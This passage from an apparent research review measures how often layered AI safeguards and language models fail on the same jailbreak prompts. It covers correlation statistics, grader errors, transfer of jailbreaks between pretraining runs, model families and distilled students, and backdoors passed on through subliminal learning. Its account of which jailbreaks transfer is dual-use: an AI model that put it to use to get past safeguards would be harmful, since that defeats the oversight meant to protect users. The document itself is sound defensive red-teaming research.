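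All of these measures can get worse when a system gets better. Suppose B's developer fixes 30 of the 36 failures that B doesn't share with A. B now fails on 30 prompts instead of 60, and the pair still fails together on 24. No prompt has become more dangerous, but the ratio rises from 10 to 20, φ rises from 0.46 to 0.68, and n falls from 1.24 to 1.11. Something similar happened when Yang added rules to a filter he was testing. The filter missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but it caught no more of those that a group of three language-model judges had missed, and it looked less independent of them. A report should therefore give the four counts in the table along with any coefficient, so that readers can see which counts changed.

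### When failures are rare

Low failure rates cause two separate problems. One is that a few prompts determine the result. Suppose A fails on only 4 of 1,000 prompts and B on 6:

| Prompts on which both fail | Ratio to chance | φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.005 | no estimate |
| 1 | 42 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 83 | 0.41 | 1.17 |

A single prompt changes the pair's result from no apparent relationship to a ratio of 42. If there are no joint failures, n can't be estimated, but a tester can calculate a lower bound for it from the highest joint failure rate compatible with the data. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had the same problem with φ on a model that their attack broke on only about 15 of 100 requests. Three repeats of the attack gave three pairs of results, with φ values of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

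The other problem is that traditional measures shrink to trivial values as events become rarer, however much data the tester collects. Weather forecasters have studied this problem because they need to score forecasts of rare storms, and *Extremal Dependence Indices*, a paper on such scores, describes it. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a formula from extreme-value theory. If two events each have a small probability p, the chance that both happen is often close to κ × p^(1/η), where the constants κ and η describe how closely the events are linked.

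Suppose κ is 1 and 1/η is 1.24. At a failure rate of 5%, φ is 0.46 and the joint failure rate is about ten times the rate expected by chance. At a failure rate of 0.01%, φ drops to 0.11, but the ratio rises to about 1,100. A reader would conclude from φ alone that the systems had become more independent, and from the ratio alone that they had become less so. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers stays at 1.24, because in this case it equals 1/η. This makes it better for comparing pairs with different low failure rates, provided there are enough joint failures to estimate it.

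### Tetrachoric correlation

Researchers sometimes use data on pairs of systems to predict how often a large group will all fail. A common tool is the Gaussian copula, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies to errors by language models. This method assumes that each system has a hidden score on every prompt, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a system fails when its score passes a threshold. Each system's failure rate sets its threshold, and the correlations between the hidden scores determine how often systems fail together.

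The correlation between two hidden scores is called the tetrachoric correlation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to estimate it in two steps. The researcher first sets the two thresholds to match each model's failure rate, then finds the correlation that makes the four counts in the table most likely. For A and B, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.8, while φ is 0.46. φ is lower because replacing a continuous score with a pass or a fail discards information. Ekström compares the two measures on medical data that Karl Pearson published in 1900. For vaccination and survival in a smallpox epidemic, φ is 0.3 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.6.

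This makes φ the wrong input for a Gaussian copula. If we put 0.46 into the copula for A and B, it predicts about 11 joint failures instead of 24, and the error grows as we add systems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. A copula with the average φ of 0.53 predicted only 0.16%, which made the models look 32 times as likely to fail together as their pairwise correlations implied. With the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, the copula predicted 2.1%, which reduced the factor to about 2.5. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly used φ.

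The tetrachoric correlation assumes that hidden scores follow a bell curve, but a table for two systems can't show whether that assumption is wrong. The hidden-score model has three adjustable numbers and the table has only three independent ones, so the model always fits perfectly. If a researcher estimates the correlation separately for every pair in a large group, the estimates may also be inconsistent with any single set of hidden scores. The usual remedy is to replace the estimates with the nearest consistent set of correlations, which lowered the average in Chen's data from 0.78 to 0.74.

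### The all-fail rate

The remaining gap in Chen's data raises a more basic problem with pairwise figures. The failure rates and φ determine the joint failure rate exactly for two systems, but for three or more, pairwise figures don't determine the all-fail rate β, whichever coefficient we use. In the two cases below, each listed pattern is equally likely, and 1 means a system fails.

| Failure patterns of three systems | Each system fails | Each pair fails together | All three fail (β) |
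|---|---|---|---|
| 111, 100, 010, 001 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 000, 110, 101, 011 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In both cases every pair is exactly independent, so every φ and every tetrachoric correlation is zero. Multiplying the three failure rates would give a β of 1/8, which is wrong both times. Pairwise figures can only limit β to a range, which here runs from 0 to 1/4, and the two cases are at opposite ends of it. If each system still failed half the time but each pair failed together on 40% of prompts, β would be between 30% and 40%.

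Chen also shows that φ can be modest even when systems share a serious weakness. Suppose 2% of prompts break every system, and each system fails independently on 5% of the rest. The φ for any pair is only about 0.28, but β is 2.2% for two systems and 2.0% for ten, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs would predict that β falls towards zero as systems are added.

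Researchers can measure β directly by giving all the systems the same prompts and counting those on which every system fails. Chen points out that β limits any method that picks one of several models' answers, because no vote or router can select a right answer that no model gave. For a set of guardrails in which any one can block an attack, β is the share of tested attacks that get past them all. Adding a system can lower β but never raise it, so β for three systems is not comparable with β for sixty-seven.

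All-fail events are often few, so β needs an error bar that works for small counts. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If every system fails on K of n prompts, the lower end of a 95% interval is the value of β at which K or more such failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which K or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Chen's 17 problems out of 330 give an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. If K is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

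1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is 3.6% for 100 prompts and 0.37% for 1,000. The interval is exact only if the prompts are independent draws from the kind of prompt in question. If fifty of them use the same jailbreak template, they will tend to fail together, and the interval will be too narrow.

### Noise in repeated runs

The invented table has only one run per prompt. With more runs, a tester can estimate each system's failure probability on each prompt, θ(x), and correlate the two lists of estimates. Even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, because random sampling makes the estimates noisy. Spearman's 1904 correction for this noise divides the observed correlation by √(rA × rB), where rA and rB are the reliabilities of the two lists. A list's reliability is its expected correlation with estimates from a fresh set of runs on the same system.

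Chang and colleagues ran every prompt 20 times on each model. To estimate reliability, they correlated the failure rates from the odd-numbered runs with those from the even-numbered runs. Each half has only ten runs and is noisier than the whole, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), to estimate the reliability of all 20 runs from the correlation between the halves. For example, if two models each have a correlation of 0.80 between their own halves, each model's reliability is 0.89, and an observed correlation of 0.80 between the models is corrected to 0.90.

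A corrected correlation can be much higher than φ for single runs. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on hacking requests, which make up half the prompts, and never on the others. Two copies of it have the same weaknesses, so their corrected correlation is 1. But φ for one run of each is only 0.11, because each copy refuses most of the hacking requests. The corrected correlation is useful for checking whether two models have the same weak points, and φ for estimating how often single runs will fail together. The corrected correlation also doesn't reflect the overall failure rate, so a model that fails half as often as another on every prompt still correlates perfectly with it.

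The correction sometimes produces a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Alotaibi and Ahmed got such values for eight of 21 pairs of safeguards, with a maximum of 1.08. They took this to mean that the observed correlations were already as high as such noisy data allow. The correction also can't remove errors that repeat on every run.

### How far an attack agrees with itself

Many red teams use a program that searches for a working prompt, and the search is another source of correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such a program on 100 harmful requests, separately against each of seven safeguards, so two safeguards faced different prompts for the same request. A correlation between their results shows whether an attacker can get the same requests past both, but not whether a single prompt would work on both. It also doesn't predict what would happen if the program attacked all seven safeguards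 working together.

To measure how much correlation the attack search produces by itself, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times, with different random seeds, against the model with no safeguards. The lists of successful requests correlated at an average φ of 0.62, so a φ of 0.60 between two safeguards is not strong evidence that they share a flaw. None of the safeguard pairs they tested clearly exceeded this baseline.

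The repeats have to use separate random seeds for each safeguard. If a safeguard neither blocks anything nor changes the search, reusing the same random numbers replays the undefended attack. Two repeats are also too few. With two repeats on the main model, no pair of safeguards was above the baseline. A third repeat lowered the baseline, which left five pairs slightly above it, but by less than the baseline's scatter.

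Two attacks on one undefended model are a demanding baseline because they share the same model and requests. A pair of safeguards can match this baseline and still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The baseline is useful only for judging whether the safeguards themselves cause the overlap.

When two safeguards receive the same prompts, the equivalent check is to add the undefended model's results as an extra column. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two filters had a φ of exactly 1.00 on 800 prompts. Neither filter blocked any of the prompts, so both sets of results were those of the model behind the filters.

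### Grader errors

Grading mistakes can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose the grader wrongly marks ten safe responses from each of A and B as failures. If the mistakes fall on the same ten prompts for both models, φ rises from 0.46 to 0.55. If they fall on different prompts at random, φ drops to about 0.38.

A grader with a consistent quirk is likely to misgrade different models on the same prompts. *LLMs as a Jury*, a 2026 study of agreement between models, initially found that all four of its models failed on 6 of 198 science questions. On inspection, two of the six shared answers were correct but in a format that the grading program did not accept, so the true all-fail rate was about 2% instead of 3%. When there are so few shared failures, a person can practically read them all.

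Random grading mistakes are also common. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader the same text twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. Two complete gradings of the same responses had an average correlation (φ) of 0.93, and no measured correlation between safeguards can be meaningfully higher than that. To reduce the noise, the researchers had the grader judge each distinct response five times and used the majority verdict wherever that response appeared. The grader sometimes refused to judge a response, mostly when the attack had worked, so treating refusals as safe would have hidden successful attacks. The researchers used a second grader from another developer to label those responses.

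Measured correlation also depends on how failure is defined. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used graders and notes that they define a successful jailbreak differently, so one can accept a response that another rejects. In Yang's tests, one judge often referred dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Counting referrals as misses also raised its φ with the other judges from 0.15–0.25 to at least 0.33.

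The best check is to have people label a sample without knowing which system produced each response. Two members of Chang's team did this for 1,200 responses from four models. The models that shared a pretraining run were still more alike than those that didn't, but the difference fell from 0.20 with the automatic grader to 0.16 with the human labels. Correcting the automatic grader's labels by formula is riskier. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if researchers estimate a grader's error rates once and apply them to several models, the corrected comparison can be in the wrong direction with high apparent confidence. Researchers have to check the grader's error rates on each model separately.

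### Difficult prompts or a shared flaw?

Even with perfect grading, researchers would like to know how much of the correlation comes from prompt difficulty and how much from something that two particular systems have in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed use a random-intercept model, which assumes that

log-odds of failure = strength of the attack against this safeguard + difficulty of this request.

In the statistical model, each safeguard has one fixed value, the difficulties of the requests follow a bell curve, and failures are independent once a request's difficulty is known. The researchers can therefore calculate the φ that difficulty alone would produce and compare it with the observed φ. For the 15 pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, the predicted φ averaged 0.49 and the observed φ averaged 0.59, so by this method difficulty explains 83% of the correlation. The researchers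 also tried a simpler method, using each request's success rate against the undefended model as its difficulty and removing its effect. By that method, difficulty explained 71% of the correlation, but only 34% on a second model that refused far more requests.

Yang scores the difficulty of each action by the share of other checks that miss it, leaving out the two under comparison. Depending on which other checks he includes and what counts as a miss, difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra joint failures. Kohli instead uses disagreement among 100 human annotators to sort questions into three levels of difficulty. In the main test, these levels explain only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve. We can't compare these percentages directly because they measure different things, but the results depend on how researchers define difficulty.

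More data of the same kind may not show why A and B fail together, because two different explanations fit the invented table. In the first, 50 of the 1,000 prompts are difficult, and A fails on 80% of these and B on 60%, independently of each other. On the other 950 prompts, A never fails and B fails about 3% of the time. In the second, both systems inherited a flaw that about 23 prompts trigger, and their remaining failures are unrelated. Both explanations give 40 failures for A, 60 for B and 24 prompts on which both fail.

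Testing more systems on the same prompts helps only if those systems don't have the flaw, in which case the analysis will attribute the failures to A and B. If the added systems do have it, they will fail on the same 23 prompts, and the analysis will count those prompts as difficult. Difficulty is always relative to some group of systems, and systems that learned from similar data may all share a flaw. To distinguish a shared flaw from difficult prompts, researchers have to change what the systems have in common, such as the pretraining run, while keeping the prompts the same.

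## Do related models inherit the same weaknesses?

Developers rarely pretrain the same model twice, so it is hard to tell whether a model's weaknesses come from its data or from the particular pretraining run. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of base models, which have been pretrained but have had no safety training. Its developers had prepared 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. They had pretrained a model with 1 billion weights three times on each recipe. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

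The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A grading program called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not, and anything other than a refusal counted as a failure. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the two models' per-prompt failure rates and corrected for sampling noise.

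| | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of failure rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, after removing general difficulty | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| A prompt that reliably breaks one model also reliably breaks the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Failure rate of the second model on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
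| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Two models from one pretraining run, called twins, fail on almost the same prompts. Using a separate pretraining run accounts for most of the drop in correlation, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. These three cases ranked in the same order of correlation in all 25 recipes. The gap between twins and separate runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

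A correlation of 0.78 between models trained on different data is still high. All the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, so any two will agree to some extent. For 1,212 of the prompts, which put 300 harmful requests into 91 attack templates, the researchers estimated how strong each template was against each model and how hard each request was for that model to refuse. The second row of the table gives the results after subtracting both effects. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore comes from the general difficulty of the templates and requests, while twins also share weaknesses to particular combinations of the two.

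A prompt "reliably" breaks a model if it works at least 90% of the time. The study's other figures imply that about 22% of the prompts reliably broke a typical model, so a carry-over of 60.9% is far above chance. The 75.0% for twins understates their similarity, because a prompt that works about 90% of the time can fall on either side of the threshold by luck. In about 240,000 comparisons between twins, only one prompt broke one twin at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time.

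A large collection of strong jailbreaks carries over well to a new training run, but a ranking of attacks is much less stable. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model still worked 92% as often on models trained on other data. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but it was the best on another training run on the same data in only 27%.

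A model's pattern of failures can also identify the pretraining run it came from. For each of the 75 runs, one twin's failure rates were compared with those of 75 candidates, one from each run. The closest match was the other twin every time, and 98% of the time when the comparison used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases.

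### Repeating a run from the same seed

Twins might resemble each other because they share a seed rather than a finished set of weights. To check this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The results still differed, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences grow during training. In a short test, the weights of same-seed runs differed after the first step. By the end of the full reruns, the weights were about 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run from a different seed were.

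After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.985 for twins and 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. The researchers also trained one run that shared only its starting weights with the original and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing detectably raised the correlation. So a developer who repeats a pretraining run with the same data, code and seed should expect a model with noticeably different weak points.

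### Which prompts fail, and how often

Two models' failures can correlate perfectly even if one model fails much more often than the other. Two models can also have the same average failure rate but opposite patterns, as when one fails on three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time and the other fails on them 70%, 40% and 10% of the time.

The data recipe had more influence on the average failure rate than on which prompts caused failures. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the average between models, while the base model within each recipe accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. This is probably because a new pretraining run makes some prompts more effective and others less so, and these changes largely cancel in an average over 3,212 prompts. The post-training seed seems to shift most prompts in the same direction, so its effect does not cancel. It barely changes which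 prompts cause failures, but four versions of one base model had average failure rates from 46.9% to 51.2%.

These percentages divide fairly small differences. On WildGuard's labels, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between base models and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The split is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with Qwen3Guard as the grader instead, the shares were 23% for the recipe, 49% for the base model and 28% for the post-training seed. We therefore can't say that data matters more than the pretraining run for how often a model fails.

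One model per recipe is a weak basis for comparing data. When recipes are ranked by the average failure rate of all six of their models, the model with the lower failure rate in a one-model-per-recipe comparison comes from the worse recipe 23.4% of the time. A single model's failure rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points. Using three separate pretraining runs reduces that to 2.0 points.

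### The grader and other limits

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which an audit with human labels lowered to 27.8%. Such mistakes could inflate the measured similarity of twins, because their responses are nearly identical.

The gap between twins and separate runs fell from 0.20 to 0.16 when people labelled the same responses. With only 100 prompts and four models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.29. Both labellers were study authors, and one had registered the study's predictions. When they discussed their 332 disagreements, they settled on that author's label 214 times. The other author's labels alone gave a gap of 0.12, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the tight intervals on the automatic labels suggest.

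The largest models had only 1 billion weights, and all of them had the same architecture and went through nearly the same post-training. Repeating the experiment at larger sizes would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

The twins are also more alike than most real sibling models, because their post-training differed only in the order of the examples. A developer who releases a new version usually changes the examples or the method too. The correlation of 0.984 is therefore probably close to the upper limit for two checkpoints that share a pretraining run.

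### Similarity between released models

Testing whether similar patterns hold among larger, widely used models means giving up some of this control. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on each model. A grader scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

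They defined a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model as its average score over the ten responses, and counted it as a success on another model if its best score there was at least 0.5. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they then measured how well strength on the source model predicted success on the target, using the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed.

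The researchers measured the similarity of two models without harmful prompts. Before a model writes a response, it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. For each of 10,000 harmless instructions, the researchers found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The more these sets of 100 overlapped between two models, the more similar they considered the models to be.

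Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another, and their strength predicted transfer better when the models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, so low similarity is not evidence of safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

This fits the finding on twins but doesn't explain it. Similar models may also share data, safety training or ancestry, and any of these could cause the transfer. The 380 pairs come from only 20 models, so they are far from independent. The measure also covers which prompts succeed, not how many.

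*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) studies the same question using models' responses instead of their internal representations, so the method can be used on models whose weights are secret. It also uses the distance between two models' behaviour to predict whether a defence will transfer from one to the other. The defences were instructions or examples added to the prompt. Tuning them on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of tuning them separately for every model.

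### Inherited weights

The simplest explanation for shared weaknesses is that one model starts from another's weights and keeps most of what the other model learned. The twins are the best evidence for this. Their safety training came after pretraining, and another run with the same safety training did not produce the same weaknesses.

Chang and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse shows up as movement along one direction in its internal activity. Chang's team measured how far each prompt moved each model's activity along this direction. Then, in one model, they changed each prompt's value to match its value in a model from another run on the same data.

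After the edit, the correlation between the two models' failures rose 49% of the way from the usual level for separate runs to the level for twins. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the correlation fell instead. About half of the difference between runs therefore seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers the refusal signal, although the experiment covered only one data recipe.

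Weaknesses can also survive fine-tuning, which companies often use to adapt a released model to a new purpose by training it a little more on their own data. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for jailbreaks on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked better on versions of the model they were found on than on versions of unrelated models. But the released models had already been through safety training, which the fine-tuned versions inherited along with the weights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

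### Shared safety data

Models might also fail on the same prompts because they learned to refuse from the same examples, which left the same gaps. In the DataDecide experiment, shared safety data was not enough to make two models' weaknesses identical. Every model in the main comparison had learned from the same safety examples, but separate runs correlated at only 0.811.

Safety data may still explain part of that 0.811. After the researchers removed the effect of general difficulty, models trained on different data recipes still correlated at 0.365. Shared safety examples could explain this, but so could the shared architecture or combinations of template and request that are difficult for models in general.

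The researchers repeated part of the experiment with safety examples from other public datasets. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original data. The effect of the pretraining run is therefore not specific to one safety dataset. However, this figure compares models that share their safety data, so it doesn't measure how much two models' weaknesses diverge when their safety data differs.

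A small difference late in pretraining may also affect what a model learns from the same safety training. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro on branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text. All the branches then received identical post-training. They refused similarly after the first stage, in which models imitate example answers, but differently after the full process.

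### Distillation

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can make models alike even if they share no pretraining run. Angell and colleagues tested its effect on jailbreaks with three pairs of models from different families, such as a Llama teacher and a Qwen student. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, but never on the teacher's responses to such requests.

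The students' internal representations became more like their teachers', with the similarity score rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that changed most. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also worked better on the teacher than before. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of released models, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. A stricter test would also train students on answers from a third model, to check whether the improvement in transfer is specific to the teacher.

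Distillation within a family, by contrast, had almost no effect on similarity. The researchers suggest this is because small models in a family have often already learned from a larger one or from the same data.

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model prefer a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, provided that it shared the teacher's base model. They explained this by showing that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

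Follow-up studies mostly support the idea that the teacher and student models must share a base. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for three animals did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to skills and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A Qwen model got better at counting letters by training on answers to unrelated questions from a copy that was better at counting them. A student from a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

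The condition has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences, using DataDecide models and Pythia, another set of small research models. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students, whose teacher lacked the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
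|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one DataDecide model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs between unrelated models, but it is much weaker than between copies of one model. Part of the signal can be how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises another explanation, which is that the most important positions in the text are the few where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

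None of these experiments tested whether the particular prompts that break a teacher also break its student, and passing on a liking for bears doesn't show that a weakness to jailbreaks would be passed on too. The closest evidence is the backdoors in *Beyond Owls*, which make it plausible that hidden flaws could spread between models with a common base, even if the developer removes everything suspicious from the training data.

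### Family or pretraining run?

A model's pretraining run is a better guide than its family to which prompts will break it. A family name can cover several runs, and even an exact model name may not identify one. Chang and colleagues found this when trying to reproduce the safety training of OLMo 2 1B, a model released by the research institute Ai2. They started from the base weights named on the model's information page, but their version's failures correlated with the released model's at only 0.81, without correction for noise, while the failures of two of their own versions correlated at 0.93. Ai2 had started from different weights stored in the same repository. When Chang and colleagues used those weights, the correlation with the released model rose to 0.95.

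Models that shared data and methods but not weights were less correlated than models that shared weights. A version of OLMo 2 1B with the same kind of post-training as the DataDecide models had an average corrected correlation of 0.67 with those trained on the dataset that makes up most of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining data. That is lower than the average between DataDecide models trained on different recipes.

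Family names can also hide similarities between unrelated models. *AnchorRep* (2026), which describes a defence against attacks that transfer between models, reports that Phi-2 and Baichuan2 have internal representations similar to those of Llama models, although neither descends from Llama. Gemma and Phi-2, which people sometimes group together, scored only 0.02 on a common measure of similarity. Grouping models by measured similarity instead of by name avoids these mistakes, but testers then have to measure the models before they can group them.

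Guardrails that read a model's internal states transferred only slightly better within a family than between families. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that safety probes trained on one model and used on another averaged 84.9 within a family and 80.8 between families, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

The distinction affects which models a red team should test. In the DataDecide experiment, about two-thirds of the error in using one model's failure pattern to represent its recipe came from the pretraining run, about a quarter from sampling and 6% from the post-training seed. Testing many models post-trained from the same run would therefore reveal little about the next run. Adding runs helps less when estimating average failure rates. Two runs with one post-training each gave a standard error of 2.4 points,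 compared with 2.9 for one run with four post-trainings, and the uncertainty ranges of these two estimates overlap.

A model's pretraining run doesn't fully describe it either, since later training can change what it refuses. Outsiders often don't know which commercial models share a run. The fingerprint might help them find out, but Chang and colleagues tested it only on models that differ in the order of their post-training examples. Commercial updates usually change much more, and it is unknown whether the fingerprint would still work after one.

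## Do models from different families fail together too?

Models from different developers usually share no weights, so we might expect their failures to be unrelated. Engineers once hoped the same of programs that different people wrote from one specification. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. The students worked separately, with instructions not to discuss the project, and each wrote a small anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, so that one set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

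All 27 programs then processed the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. A University of Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a University of California program failed on all of them, compared with less than one shared failure expected by chance. Another pair from the two universities shared 15 failures, with about 11 expected by chance.

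Programmers working alone still tended to make the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but sometimes goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily, leaving the common ones behind. Something similar could happen to language models if every developer trains against the same published jailbreaks.

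Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Some of the coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of the programs, that affected the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) developed a formal model of why this happens, and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

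### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had promoted the use of several program versions, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and that the acceptance tests were too weak. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

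Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had published no test of independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, that reached the same conclusion as theirs. This is one side's account of a heated argument, but the point about identical faults is sound and applies equally to jailbreaks, since one prompt may exploit different weaknesses in two models.

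Redundancy still helped in the experiment. A majority vote among three of the programs failed 0.004% of the time on average, about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across pairs of models. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly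 had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

After adjusting for other factors, models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered much more on Helm. If two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted agreement rises from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared company or a shared base architecture does.

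Using their measure CAPA, which corrects for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It isn't clear that the models are becoming more alike, because the questions they still get wrong as they improve may increasingly be ones with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

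A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint failure rate.

### How often every model fails

Chen measured joint failures directly in a pool of 15 recent models from nine providers. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors (φ) was 0.528 within a family and 0.459 between families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. Choosing the second model from another family therefore removed only a small part of the correlation.

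Chen's larger pool contained 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with the 2.1% predicted from pairwise figures. The best single model failed on 16.4% of the problems, and the other 66 models also failed on nearly a third of those. Chen found the same kind of excess on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed together on 5 out of 63.

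When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, at least one model got each question right. This is weak evidence of their knowledge, because some model will nearly always guess correctly. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, they would all be wrong about once in three million questions. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, and they all failed on the same 10. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51%, so the questions had become harder as well as less open to guessing. Still, the all-fail rate on a multiple-choice test may greatly underestimate how often all the models would fail on tasks where they write their own answers.

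### Lower correlation, similar joint failure

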